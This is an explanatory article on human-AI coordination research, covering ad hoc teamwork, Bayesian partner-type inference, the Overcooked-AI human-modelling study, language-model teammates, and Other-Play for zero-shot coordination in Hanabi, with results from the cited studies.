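# Human-AI coordination research: ad hoc teamwork, Overcooked-AI and Other-Play

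## The problem of an unfamiliar partner, and ad hoc teamwork

Human-AI coordination research is the study of how to build AI agents that can work with partners they have never met, especially humans. The difficulty is that even competent partners with the same goal may not have a shared plan. For example, two cooks who have just met and want to make onion soup need one person to fetch the onions and the other to fetch a plate. It doesn't matter who does which, but if they haven't agreed, they may both fetch the same thing and be left without the other.

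Researchers model such situations as common-payoff games with partial information. "Common payoff" means that all players receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. "Partial information" means that each player sees only part of the game. For example, one cook may not be able to see into the pot behind the other. At each step, every player receives an observation and picks an action. The actions together change the state of the game, possibly with some chance involved, and the players receive their shared reward. They aim for the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones.

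A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it has observed. J(π₁, π₂) is the expected total reward when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. The *best response* to a partner's policy π₂ is the π₁ that makes J(π₁, π₂) largest. The best response to a set of partners is the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged across the set.

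The standard way to train agents for these games is *self-play*, in which one learning agent controls all the players, so it only ever plays with itself. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J. Several pairs often tie, and which of them a training run finds depends on its *seed*, the random starting point of the run. One run may end with the first player always on onions and the second always on plates, while a run from another seed ends with the roles reversed. Each pair has settled on a *convention*, an arbitrary agreement about what an action means or who does what, such as driving on the left, which works only if both partners share it. Self-play does nothing to discourage conventions, since the partner in training always shares them. They do little harm in a competitive game like chess, where a player doesn't need its opponent to understand its moves.

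In a cooperative game, the harm shows up in *cross-play*, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. The experimenter trains pair A and pair B from different seeds, swaps the partners, and averages the scores of the two mixed pairs. In the kitchen just described, A's first player and B's second player both fetch onions, while the players in the other mixed pair both bring plates. Neither mixed pair makes any soup, although both original pairs played flawlessly.

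The work belongs to Cooperative AI, a research programme on cooperation among AI systems and people. The players here have the same interests, and the only difficulty is acting together with a stranger. Much of the programme instead studies parties whose interests partly conflict, and so deals with bargaining, trust and commitment.

### What the agent knows of its partner, and when

Three problems have similar names but differ in what an agent can know about its partner and when it can know it.

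In *ad hoc teamwork*, the agent learns about its teammates during play. It already has general experience of the task, and perhaps of other teammates, but must work out from the new teammates' behaviour how best to cooperate with them.

In *zero-shot coordination*, all training happens before the agents meet, and there is no time to update a policy afterwards. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask which training method several designers who cannot confer should all adopt so that their separately trained agents play well together at first meeting. Their example is a set of firms whose autonomous vehicles meet in traffic situations that none of the firms foresaw. An agent in this setting may assume that its partner's designer was also preparing for unfamiliar partners, whereas an ad hoc teammate cannot.

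In *human-AI coordination* the partner is a person. The designer cannot choose how that person learned to play, and people differ from one another and change as they play. But the designer may have recordings of people playing the game, and can fit a model to them before the agent plays with anyone. The designer can decide separately whether the agent also adapts during play.

Researchers do not draw these boundaries consistently. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. Hu and colleagues separate the two mainly by whether the agent has time to learn about its partner. Their distinction is more useful for comparing methods because it determines whether an agent needs a way to infer what its partner is like. Many later papers use "zero-shot"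 for play with any unfamiliar partner, including one the agent learns about throughout the game. The distinction matters in practice. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) cites analyses in which even strong zero-shot methods struggle when partners have to work out a protocol while playing.

### The ad hoc teamwork challenge

The first version of the problem came from robot soccer. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (2005), Bowling and McCracken studied a single agent that joins an existing team of players it does not know, each with its own skills and ways of coordinating. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues generalized the problem and challenged the field to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which all of them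 can contribute. In their opening example, a cyclist falls badly in a park abroad and several bystanders run to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but they do not know who has a phone or who knows first aid, and they do not all speak the same language.

Mirsky and colleagues later set out three assumptions behind the challenge. The agent and its teammates have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. The agent cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, though its actions may influence what they do. All of them share a common goal, though some teammates may also have other aims that do not conflict with it.

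Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two candidate teammates. The evaluator draws a task at random, then draws from a pool of agents a team that can do the task to some minimum standard. The evaluator replaces a random member of the team with the first candidate and records the team's score, then does the same with the second candidate in the same place on the same task. The candidate with the higher total over many draws is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. An agent may do well with one pool of partners and badly with another, so its score depends on both the agent and the pool.

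A good teammate adjusts to what others do, and may also give up some reward to inform them. Stone and colleagues describe a game, which Stone and Kraus had analysed separately, where two players take turns at a slot machine with three arms. One player, the teacher, knows each arm's average payoff. The other, the learner, does not know the averages and can reach only the two worse arms. It always pulls whichever of them has paid best so far. Playing alone, the teacher would always pull the best arm. With the learner present, it may do better to sometimes pull a worse arm, so that the learner sees the result and chooses better afterwards.

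### Inferring the partner's type

Most early agents for ad hoc teamwork use the type-based method. A *type* is a complete hypothesis about how a partner behaves. It assigns a probability to each action the partner might take next, given what has happened so far.

1. The designer gives the agent a library of types. These may be programs written by hand, models fitted to records of earlier teammates, or policies from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).
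2. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each type before it has seen the partner do anything. Without better information it treats all types as equally likely.
3. After each action of the partner, the agent multiplies the probability of each type by the probability which that type gave to the action. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' theorem.
4. The agent plans a best response to its current belief, weighting the types by their probabilities, and acts. Then it returns to step 3.

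*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) formalizes the rule as Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. The name refers to John Harsanyi's theory of games in which players are unsure of each other's types, and to Richard Bellman's equation for planning over many steps.

In the kitchen example, suppose the agent's library has two types of partner. An "onion carrier" fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and a plate with probability 0.2, and a "plate carrier" does the reverse. The pair earns a point whenever the two of them fetch different things. At first the agent considers both types equally likely, so it has no reason to prefer fetching either item. When the partner fetches an onion, the probability of "onion carrier" rises to 0.8. After a second onion, the two types have weights 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability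 of "onion carrier" is 0.32 / 0.34, or about 0.94. The agent should now fetch a plate, which earns a point if the partner fetches another onion. The probability of that is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, which is lower than 0.94 because even an onion carrier sometimes fetches a plate.

Two observations were enough here because the library contained the partner's true type. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), Albrecht and Stone say the method is attractive because it can often identify the partner's type after only a few actions if that type, or one close to it, is in the library.

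The first experiments support this. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) used a hunting game in which four predators on a grid must surround a randomly moving prey. The edges of the grid wrap around, so the prey can't be trapped in a corner. The agent replaced one predator and was given four possible types of teammate, but not told which type it had joined. On a 20-by-20 grid with one of the harder types, it needed 27.8 steps on average to complete the capture, against 26.1 when it was told the type at the start. If it had copied its teammates' behaviour, the capture would have taken 173 steps. But planning for the wrong type could slow the capture. On a small grid, an agent that planned for teammates who ignore each other took 9.9 steps instead of 5.7 when its teammates actually made way for each other.

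### Partners outside the library

The type-based method has no hypothesis for a partner who matches none of its types. Suppose the partner in the kitchen strictly alternates between fetching an onion and fetching a plate. After each onion, the agent's belief in "onion carrier" rises to 0.8, so the agent goes for a plate, and so does the partner. After each plate, the belief falls back to 0.5, and the agent has no reason to prefer either item. If it then picks at random, it earns a point on a quarter of the fetches. An agent that ignored its partner and picked at random every time would earn a point on half of them. More observation will not help, because the partner's record fits both types equally badly and the belief keeps moving between 0.5 and 0.8.

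A second weakness comes from the multiplication in step 3. If a type gives some action probability zero and the partner takes that action once, the type's weight falls to zero and stays there, however well the type predicted the partner's other actions. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016), therefore use a gentler update. They define a type's loss as one minus the probability it gave to the observed action, and multiply its weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is at most 0.5. A wrong prediction can then at most halve a type's weight. This update is also slower to identify the partner's type. With η at 0.5, the two onion fetches in the example raise "onion carrier" only to 0.69.

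How much an incomplete library hurts performance depends on the game. Barrett, Stone and Kraus also tested their agent with hunting teams that students had written for a class, none of which matched its four types. On the large grid, teams caught the prey in 26.5 steps with the agent and 37.8 with the student's own fourth predator in its place. This is probably because the prey's position determines much of what any competent hunter does, so even a wrong type predicts many moves correctly. In the kitchen, nothing similar determines who fetches onions, so a library that lacks the partner's convention gives the agent no such basis for predicting what the partner will do.

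Some partners respond to the agent. Imagine a cook who watches the agent and always fetches whatever the agent leaves. If the agent starts with plates, the cook brings onions, and the agent concludes that it has met an onion carrier. It will keep fetching plates even if the onions are right beside it and the plates are across the room, since nothing it observes will contradict that conclusion. A designer can account for this cook by adding a "follower" type to the library, because a type's behaviour can depend on the agent's own moves. A partner who is running the same kind of inference is harder to deal with. Suppose two copies of the example's agent work together, and both favour onions when undecided. Both fetch onions, each decides that the other is an onion carrier, and both switch to plates. Seeing the other fetch plates returns each agent to even odds, so both go back to onions. They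 choose the same item at every step. Random tie-breaking would eventually end the cycle, but neither agent's beliefs include the true explanation, that the other is adapting too.

### Strategies and capabilities

Recent work still infers the partner but replaces the hand-written library. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that the common approach of training one agent as a best response to a large pool of varied partners tends to produce a generalist policy that does tolerably with all of them without adapting to any. They instead train ten partners for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which two players make and deliver soup, and group together partners who score well in cross-play with each other. For each group, they train a specialist agent as a best response. They also train neural networks to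 predict a partner's next task, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish, with one network for each group and one for all groups together. At every step of play, the agent finds the group whose network has agreed most closely with the general one over the game so far, and uses that group's specialist.

This agent matched or beat the single generalist in six of seven test kitchens when the players could see everything, and in all seven when their view was restricted. Its test partners were new to it, but they were AI agents trained with the same algorithm as the ten partners it had learned from, with different random adjustments to their rewards. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested a strategy-inferring agent with people, in a study that collected data from 119 participants. That agent earned significantly higher team scores than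 both of the agents it was compared with. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the problem to language models, testing whether they can cooperate in ordinary language without shared training or an agreed protocol.

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that infers what its partner is able to do, which is more basic than the partner's strategy. A housemate who never carries heavy boxes may prefer other chores or may have a bad back, and only the second will still be true when the chores change. The agent represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, with ten in its version of Overcooked, such as being able to chop or handle plates. It guesses many such lists, simulates how the game would have gone under each, and keeps the guesses whose simulated games resemble the real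 one.

With simulated partners in Overcooked, the agent's estimates of its partner's capabilities improved over five tasks, until about a fifth of the entries were wrong, and it assigned the partner fewer impossible jobs. But for two of the three kinds of partner, the share of the agent's moves that the partner had to correct hardly changed. An agent can know that a cook is able to fetch both onions and plates without knowing which the cook will fetch next. Capabilities were harder to infer from human play. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people and ran the inference on the recordings afterwards. When they compared each game with a single ideal plan, the agent was often left with almost no guesses that fitted, because people did not follow that plan. Comparing each game with up to fifty varied plans cut the error substantially, in the worst case from 75% of the entries to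 39%.

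## The 2019 Overcooked study: training with a model of the human

An agent that infers its partner's habits during play starts each game knowing little about that partner. If the partner will be a person, the designer can instead record people playing the game beforehand and train the agent to work with someone who plays as they do. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues compared this approach with the usual practice of training agents only with other agents. They built a game for the study, Overcooked-AI, which has become the field's standard test.

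### Mistakes in competition and cooperation

Self-play and similar methods had produced agents that did very well against human experts at Go and StarCraft without training against people. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked because the games were competitive. They illustrated this with two small games in which the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

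The first game is zero-sum, so the human wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, expecting the human to go left, which gives the agent 3. If the human goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because both get 8 if the human then goes right. If the human goes left by mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

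The agent's payoff is u(a, h) when it plays a and the human plays h. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks the a with the largest minimum of u(a, h) over h, so it gets at least the payoff it planned for, whatever the human does. In the common-payoff game, an agent that trusts its partner to play perfectly picks the a with the largest maximum over h, so it gets at most the payoff it planned for. A more careful agent would need a model of how people play, so that it could estimate how likely each human move is and choose the a with the highest expected payoff.

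### The game and its five kitchens

Two cooks move around a grid. At each timestep, each cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for instance to pick up an onion or put one in a pot. A soup takes three onions and 20 timesteps of cooking. A cook must then put it on a plate and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. A test game lasts 400 timesteps.

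The five kitchen maps, or layouts, are difficult in different ways:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area, one closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving counter. It tests whether they choose the jobs that suit their positions.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, so the cooks need to travel in compatible directions.
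- Forced Coordination splits the ingredients and equipment between the two sides. Neither cook can serve a soup alone, and they have to pass things across a counter.
- Counter Circuit is a larger loop. The efficient method, which is not obvious, is to pass onions over the central counter instead of carrying them around it.

### Cloning a human player

For each layout, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, totalling about 18,000 timesteps. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning that copies the actions people took. Each model receives a description of the situation, including the positions of the nearest onion, the nearest pot and the other cook, and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the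 model gave to the action the person took. Each model therefore learns what people tend to do, whether or not those actions earn points.

One of the two models served as a training partner, and the other, the human proxy, stood in for a person in the tests. Using the same model for both would have rewarded an agent for exploiting its quirks. Both models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other cook, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model take a random action.

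They then made the first model part of the game environment and used reinforcement learning to train a best response to it, an agent that scores as highly as possible alongside the cloned human. In four of the five layouts, the agent began with self-play and gradually switched to the human model, because agents that started with a competent human model tended to leave the cooking to it.

The study compared this human-aware agent with several others. One was trained by ordinary self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which a small group of agents train in pairs and a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, regularly replaces the worst. Because such an agent trains with more than one partner, it might cope better with strangers. A third was the cloned human model itself, included to test whether imitating people was enough. Two more were planners.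 One computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step of its own part, and replanned after seeing what its partner did. The other planned around the cloned human's expected moves.

The final agent, the "gold standard", trained directly with the proxy used in the test. Its score shows roughly how high a well-prepared agent can score with that partner. Without this comparison, a low score for the self-play agent could mean only that the proxy played badly.

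### Results with the proxy

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the human proxy, where they struggled even to match the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. The proxy's weakness explains some of the drop, since even the gold-standard agent scored lower with the proxy than the self-play agent did with its own copy. It does not explain the rest, since the gold-standard agent scored much higher with the same proxy than the self-play and population-trained agents did.

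The planners were fast enough to test in only two layouts. The joint planner did better than the self-play agent when paired with itself, but its score also collapsed with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved without delay and the human model was much slower. A planner that used the proxy itself as its model of the partner did better. But the planner that used the other cloned model often got caught in loops with the proxy and scored little or nothing, even though both models came from the same kind of recordings in the same kitchen. An imperfect human model hurt reinforcement learning less than it hurt planning here, perhaps because the planning tests removed all randomness from the players' choices, which left them no way out of a loop.

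### Results with people

Sixty people recruited online then played with the agents. Each person played all five layouts with only one kind of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-aware). The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, gave F(2, 224) = 6.49. A value that large would occur in fewer than one study in a hundred if all three agents were equally good. Follow-up tests found the human-aware agent significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

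How the self-play agents failed is more informative than the averages. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to serve soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually moved in only one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, and the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. The human-aware agent held its course when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but adapted to the person's route when bringing onions. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) similarly reports that people paired with a self-play agent in Overcooked-AI spent their effort dodging it.

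The statistical evidence is weaker than the main result suggests. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 41 games in which people had not tried to cooperate and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06), though the advantage over the population-trained agent held. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), one referee noted that the error bars were clearly separate in only two layouts and asked for larger studies with more varied tasks. Another pointed out that research on human-robot interaction had long modelled people as imperfect. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledged this, and their study added a test of that idea against deep reinforcement learning.

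### What the comparison can and cannot support

The study shows that its self-play agents were poor partners and that a human model helped, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the model's resemblance to people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the cloned models scored well below an average person when paired with themselves. The human-aware agent had therefore trained with a partner unlike the people it later played with, and Carroll and colleagues say it did less well with people in these layouts. That fits their explanation, but the proxy was also poor in both layouts, so the simulated results there are the least trustworthy. Carroll and colleagues also considered that their agent may have benefited merely from seeing more varied situations in training, a possibility that later experiments examined.

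The gap between the agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for instance, an agent carrying soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even with a person standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. The proxy could not learn during a game. If the guess is right, tests with such proxies exaggerate how badly a rigid agent does with real people, at least once those people have got used to it. The tests also don't measure the burden on the person, who does all the adjusting.

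The human-aware agent, by contrast, trained with a partner that never changed its behaviour, so the agent could not learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first training partners that learn to adapt to a set of fixed, hand-designed agents, then training the final agent with those adaptive partners. Its version of Overcooked has three recipes, and the two cooks must settle on the same one without talking. In a study with 25 people, the resulting agents succeeded more often than the comparison agents. Training the partners required no human recordings, but the method assumes that people adapt in roughly the way those partners do.

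### Later uses of human recordings

Patrick Zhang, Yancheng Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have used Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). Many still depend on models trained to imitate human players. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) added four layouts with 28 to 31 usable recordings each, and again trained two sets of models on separate halves of the data. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reused the 2019 models in three of the original layouts.

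Other work uses recordings of human play to test agents rather than to train them. Patrick Zhang's group trained its agents without human data, then tested them with a cloned human and with 73 people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) follows the same pattern. It reports that human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents, and attributes this to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played. Tests with people are still necessary because a clone trained on a small number of games can't represent that range of experience.

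### Language models as partners

Training on large amounts of human writing may teach a language model something about how people share work, even without recordings of the game. Researchers have tried such models as Overcooked partners, though newer models have since surpassed most of those tested. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier that played from images of the kitchen. OpenAI's o3 predicted another player's next action 40.5% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing. It was much worse at playing, scoring 15.6 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong reference agent scores 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 17.1.

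Agents that leave the individual steps to ordinary software do much better. In ProAgent, a language model infers the partner's intention and chooses a task, such as fetching an onion, and a separate program carries it out. Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare ProAgent with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with a new method, in which GPT-4o writes if-then rules before the game and revises them after practice. Each agent's score is averaged over several partners, one a model trained to imitate human play and the rest other AI agents. The table gives the scores in the two layouts where the 2019 human models were poor, with the agent as first and then as second player.

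| Agent | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 30.0 / 36.3 | 12.5 / 28.8 |
| Cloned human | 47.5 / 40.0 | 40.0 / 21.3 |
| Best agent from reinforcement learning | 85.0 / 86.3 | 56.3 / 61.3 |
| ProAgent | 108.3 / 106.0 | 56.7 / 33.3 |
| GPT-4o's written rules | 117.8 / 116.0 | 62.7 / 35.6 |

In Counter Circuit, both language-model methods scored roughly three to four times as much as the self-play agent and beat the best reinforcement-learning agent. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks must hand things over, they still beat the self-play agent, but as the second player they scored far below the best reinforcement-learning agent. The researchers attribute this to rules refined with one partner, which fit that partner's habits, such as when to leave an onion on the counter, and fail with a partner who has different habits.

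The comparison did not include a human-aware agent like the one in the 2019 study. ProAgent was too slow for a live game, so it did not play with people. Twenty volunteers played with the agent that follows the written rules and with two simplified versions of it. The full version, which predicts the person's next task and chooses its own to fit, had the highest average in all five layouts. With AI partners, a version that did not act directly on the prediction had done better than the full version in three of the five, so the ranking with AI partners was a poor guide to the ranking with people.

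In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), Shao Zhang, Xihuai Wang and colleagues dealt with the delay by splitting the agent in two. A simple program picks the next task at once, while a language model reviews the game in the background, describes the human partner's habits and rewrites the program's rules. They tested the agent with 71 students, 68 of whom provided usable data, in a harder, real-time version of Overcooked with burgers, expiring orders and beef that can burn. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, averaged 111.5 points on one map and 160.6 on the other, against 99.0 and 115.0 for ReAct, a common method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. The gain on the first map is small next to the standard errors of 5.4 and 9.9, but the gain on the second is clear. Removing the part that models the human lowered the average by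 only about eight points on each map, so most of the second map's gain came from other parts of the design. All the agents in the study used language models, so it doesn't show how they would compare with one trained on recordings of people.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, found that language-model agents often continue an old plan after their partner has visibly switched tasks. An agent may correctly conclude that the other cook is now bringing the onions and still go to fetch one. Their remedy resembles the type-based method, with the partner's possible tasks as the types. It interrupts the agent's plan when the partner's moves contradict the current best guess about the partner's task. In tests with AI partners, simpler rules for when to replan could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more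 than 100 times a game, roughly a hundred times as often as their method.

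## Other-Play and zero-shot coordination in Hanabi

Other-Play changes self-play so that agents don't pick up certain arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues designed it for zero-shot coordination between agents whose designers cannot confer. It requires no data about the partner, whereas the methods described so far try to learn a partner's conventions during play or from recordings.

### The lever game

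Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, and the random seed determines which one. An agent playing with itself always chooses the same lever as its partner, so it scores 1. Two separately trained agents match only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. If both had pulled the tenth lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

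Practising with many self-play agents would not help. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the best response to such a group is still to pull one of the nine levers, because none of its members ever pulls the tenth. Pulling the tenth is a good choice only if the partner was also preparing to play with a stranger.

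The nine levers differ only in their labels, so swapping any of them changes nothing that matters. A *symmetry* is a relabelling φ of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. For any states s and s′ and any action a, it must satisfy

P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the probability of moving to the next state, and the same must hold for rewards and observations. For example, if a robot has to reach the centre of a square room, reflecting the room from left to right is a symmetry, provided that the actions "left" and "right" are swapped too. Applying φ to a policy π gives φ(π), which behaves in the relabelled game exactly as π did in the original.

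The two training objectives differ only in the partner:

- Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂).
- Other-Play looks for the pair that maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

Suppose both players always pull lever 3. This scores 1 under self-play but an average of 1/9 under Other-Play, because the relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine equivalent levers equally often. The tenth lever has no equivalent to swap with, so always pulling it scores 0.9. If both players pull the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine, the average score is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1, when they always pull the tenth.

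At the start of every game, the training program draws a random relabelling for each player, and each player sees the game and acts in it through its own labels. The two draws must be separate because, if both players had the same relabelling, "pull lever 3" would send them both to the same new lever and the convention would still succeed. Nothing else about training changes, so Other-Play can be added to any self-play algorithm.

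Hu and colleagues argued that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, and that no other stable choice of methods scores higher. The argument assumes that the players share no labels and that the partner also uses Other-Play. A human partner may meet neither condition. Two people choosing from ten levers in a row might both pull the first one because it is first, but an Other-Play agent trained to ignore position could not follow that convention.

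### Hanabi with other agents

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has cards numbered 1 to 5 in each of five colours, and the team tries to build a pile of each colour in ascending order. Each correctly placed card earns a point, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives one of a limited supply of hints. A hint identifies all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The game ends early after three wrongly played cards.

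Since hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Self-play agents do this with arbitrary codes. In one pairing of agents from separate training runs, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card". Other-Play treats the five colours as interchangeable, which gives 120 possible relabellings. A code that attaches a special meaning to blue then fails in training, because the partner may see blue as red. The numbers are not interchangeable, since the 1s have to be played first.

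Hu and colleagues started from a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. They tested it with and without Other-Play, and with and without an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard. They trained 12 agents for each of the four versions, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
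|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Base + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores were nearly identical, so they did not predict the differences in cross-play. Other-Play raised the base method's cross-play score by almost 13 points, but the auxiliary task alone, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised it by 15. Hu and colleagues think the task helped by encouraging agents to act on what they know about their cards. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task raised the score by more than four further points, although part of that gain was due to one bad agent. Without the worst agent in each group, the scores in the last two rows would be 21.09 and 22.49.

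### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Each deck was played by two different people, one with each agent, so that a lucky deal could not favour either agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. In those games they kept the points they had already scored, although the usual rules would have given them zero. The Other-Play agent's team did better on 15 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3 (p = 0.004).

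No one could have predicted the self-play agent's low score with people from its cross-play results. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, close to the Other-Play agents' 22.07. Runs of the same program can arrive at similar conventions that people don't share. Hu and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary for playing well with people, and this result suggests that it is far from sufficient. Human mistakes may have caused some of the lost points with both agents. The participants did not play with each other, so the test can't separate the effect of these mistakes from that of mismatched conventions.

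Beating a self-play agent is also a weak test. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each without being told which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One person said of the other agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, people felt negatively about the Other-Play agent even when the team scored well.

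Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent most, while novices rated the two agents about the same. This is probably because experienced players have their own conventions, which SmartBot partly shares. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes SmartBot as using common human conventions. Siu and colleagues note that Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, so they are not the partners Other-Play assumes. Their participants were mostly experienced, and a more typical group might have been less critical.

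### Several solutions to the same objective

Other-Play's optimality argument also relied on the unstated assumption that the objective has only one best solution. Treutlein and colleagues found a simple game where it has two. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. They gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did.

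The levers are interchangeable, so the players can only choose at random in the first round, and they match half the time. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, so Other-Play does not favor either. But when an agent that repeats is paired with one that switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so they average −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same problem may explain why Other-Play without the auxiliary task scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

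Their remedy is to train several Other-Play policies and choose between them with a shared tie-breaking rule. They used a neural network with fixed random weights to score each policy and picked the highest-scoring one. They proved that a suitable rule of this kind is optimal under the original definition of the problem, and it worked in their experiments. They still consider it unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary random network could have agreed on a convention instead. They propose letting designers share the general idea of a training method, but not its code, settings or seeds, though they concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

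Most experiments don't meet that standard because they run one program with different seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play. They created 22 versions of the algorithm by varying details such as network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each in Yokai, another cooperative card game. They discarded half the versions for playing too poorly even with themselves. Agents from the remaining 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

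This is good evidence that Other-Play does not depend on those details. It is weaker evidence that the method works when separate designers build the agents, because one team made all the versions by adjusting the same algorithm. Independent teams might interpret the method's description in ways that changing settings would not capture. The test also covered only one game.

### Reading nothing into a partner's past moves

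Other-Play requires the game's symmetries as input, and these may be hard to find in a complicated environment. It also doesn't prevent agents from learning arbitrary conventions that preserve those symmetries. In Hanabi, two Other-Play agents can still learn that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", since relabelling the colours doesn't change that convention.

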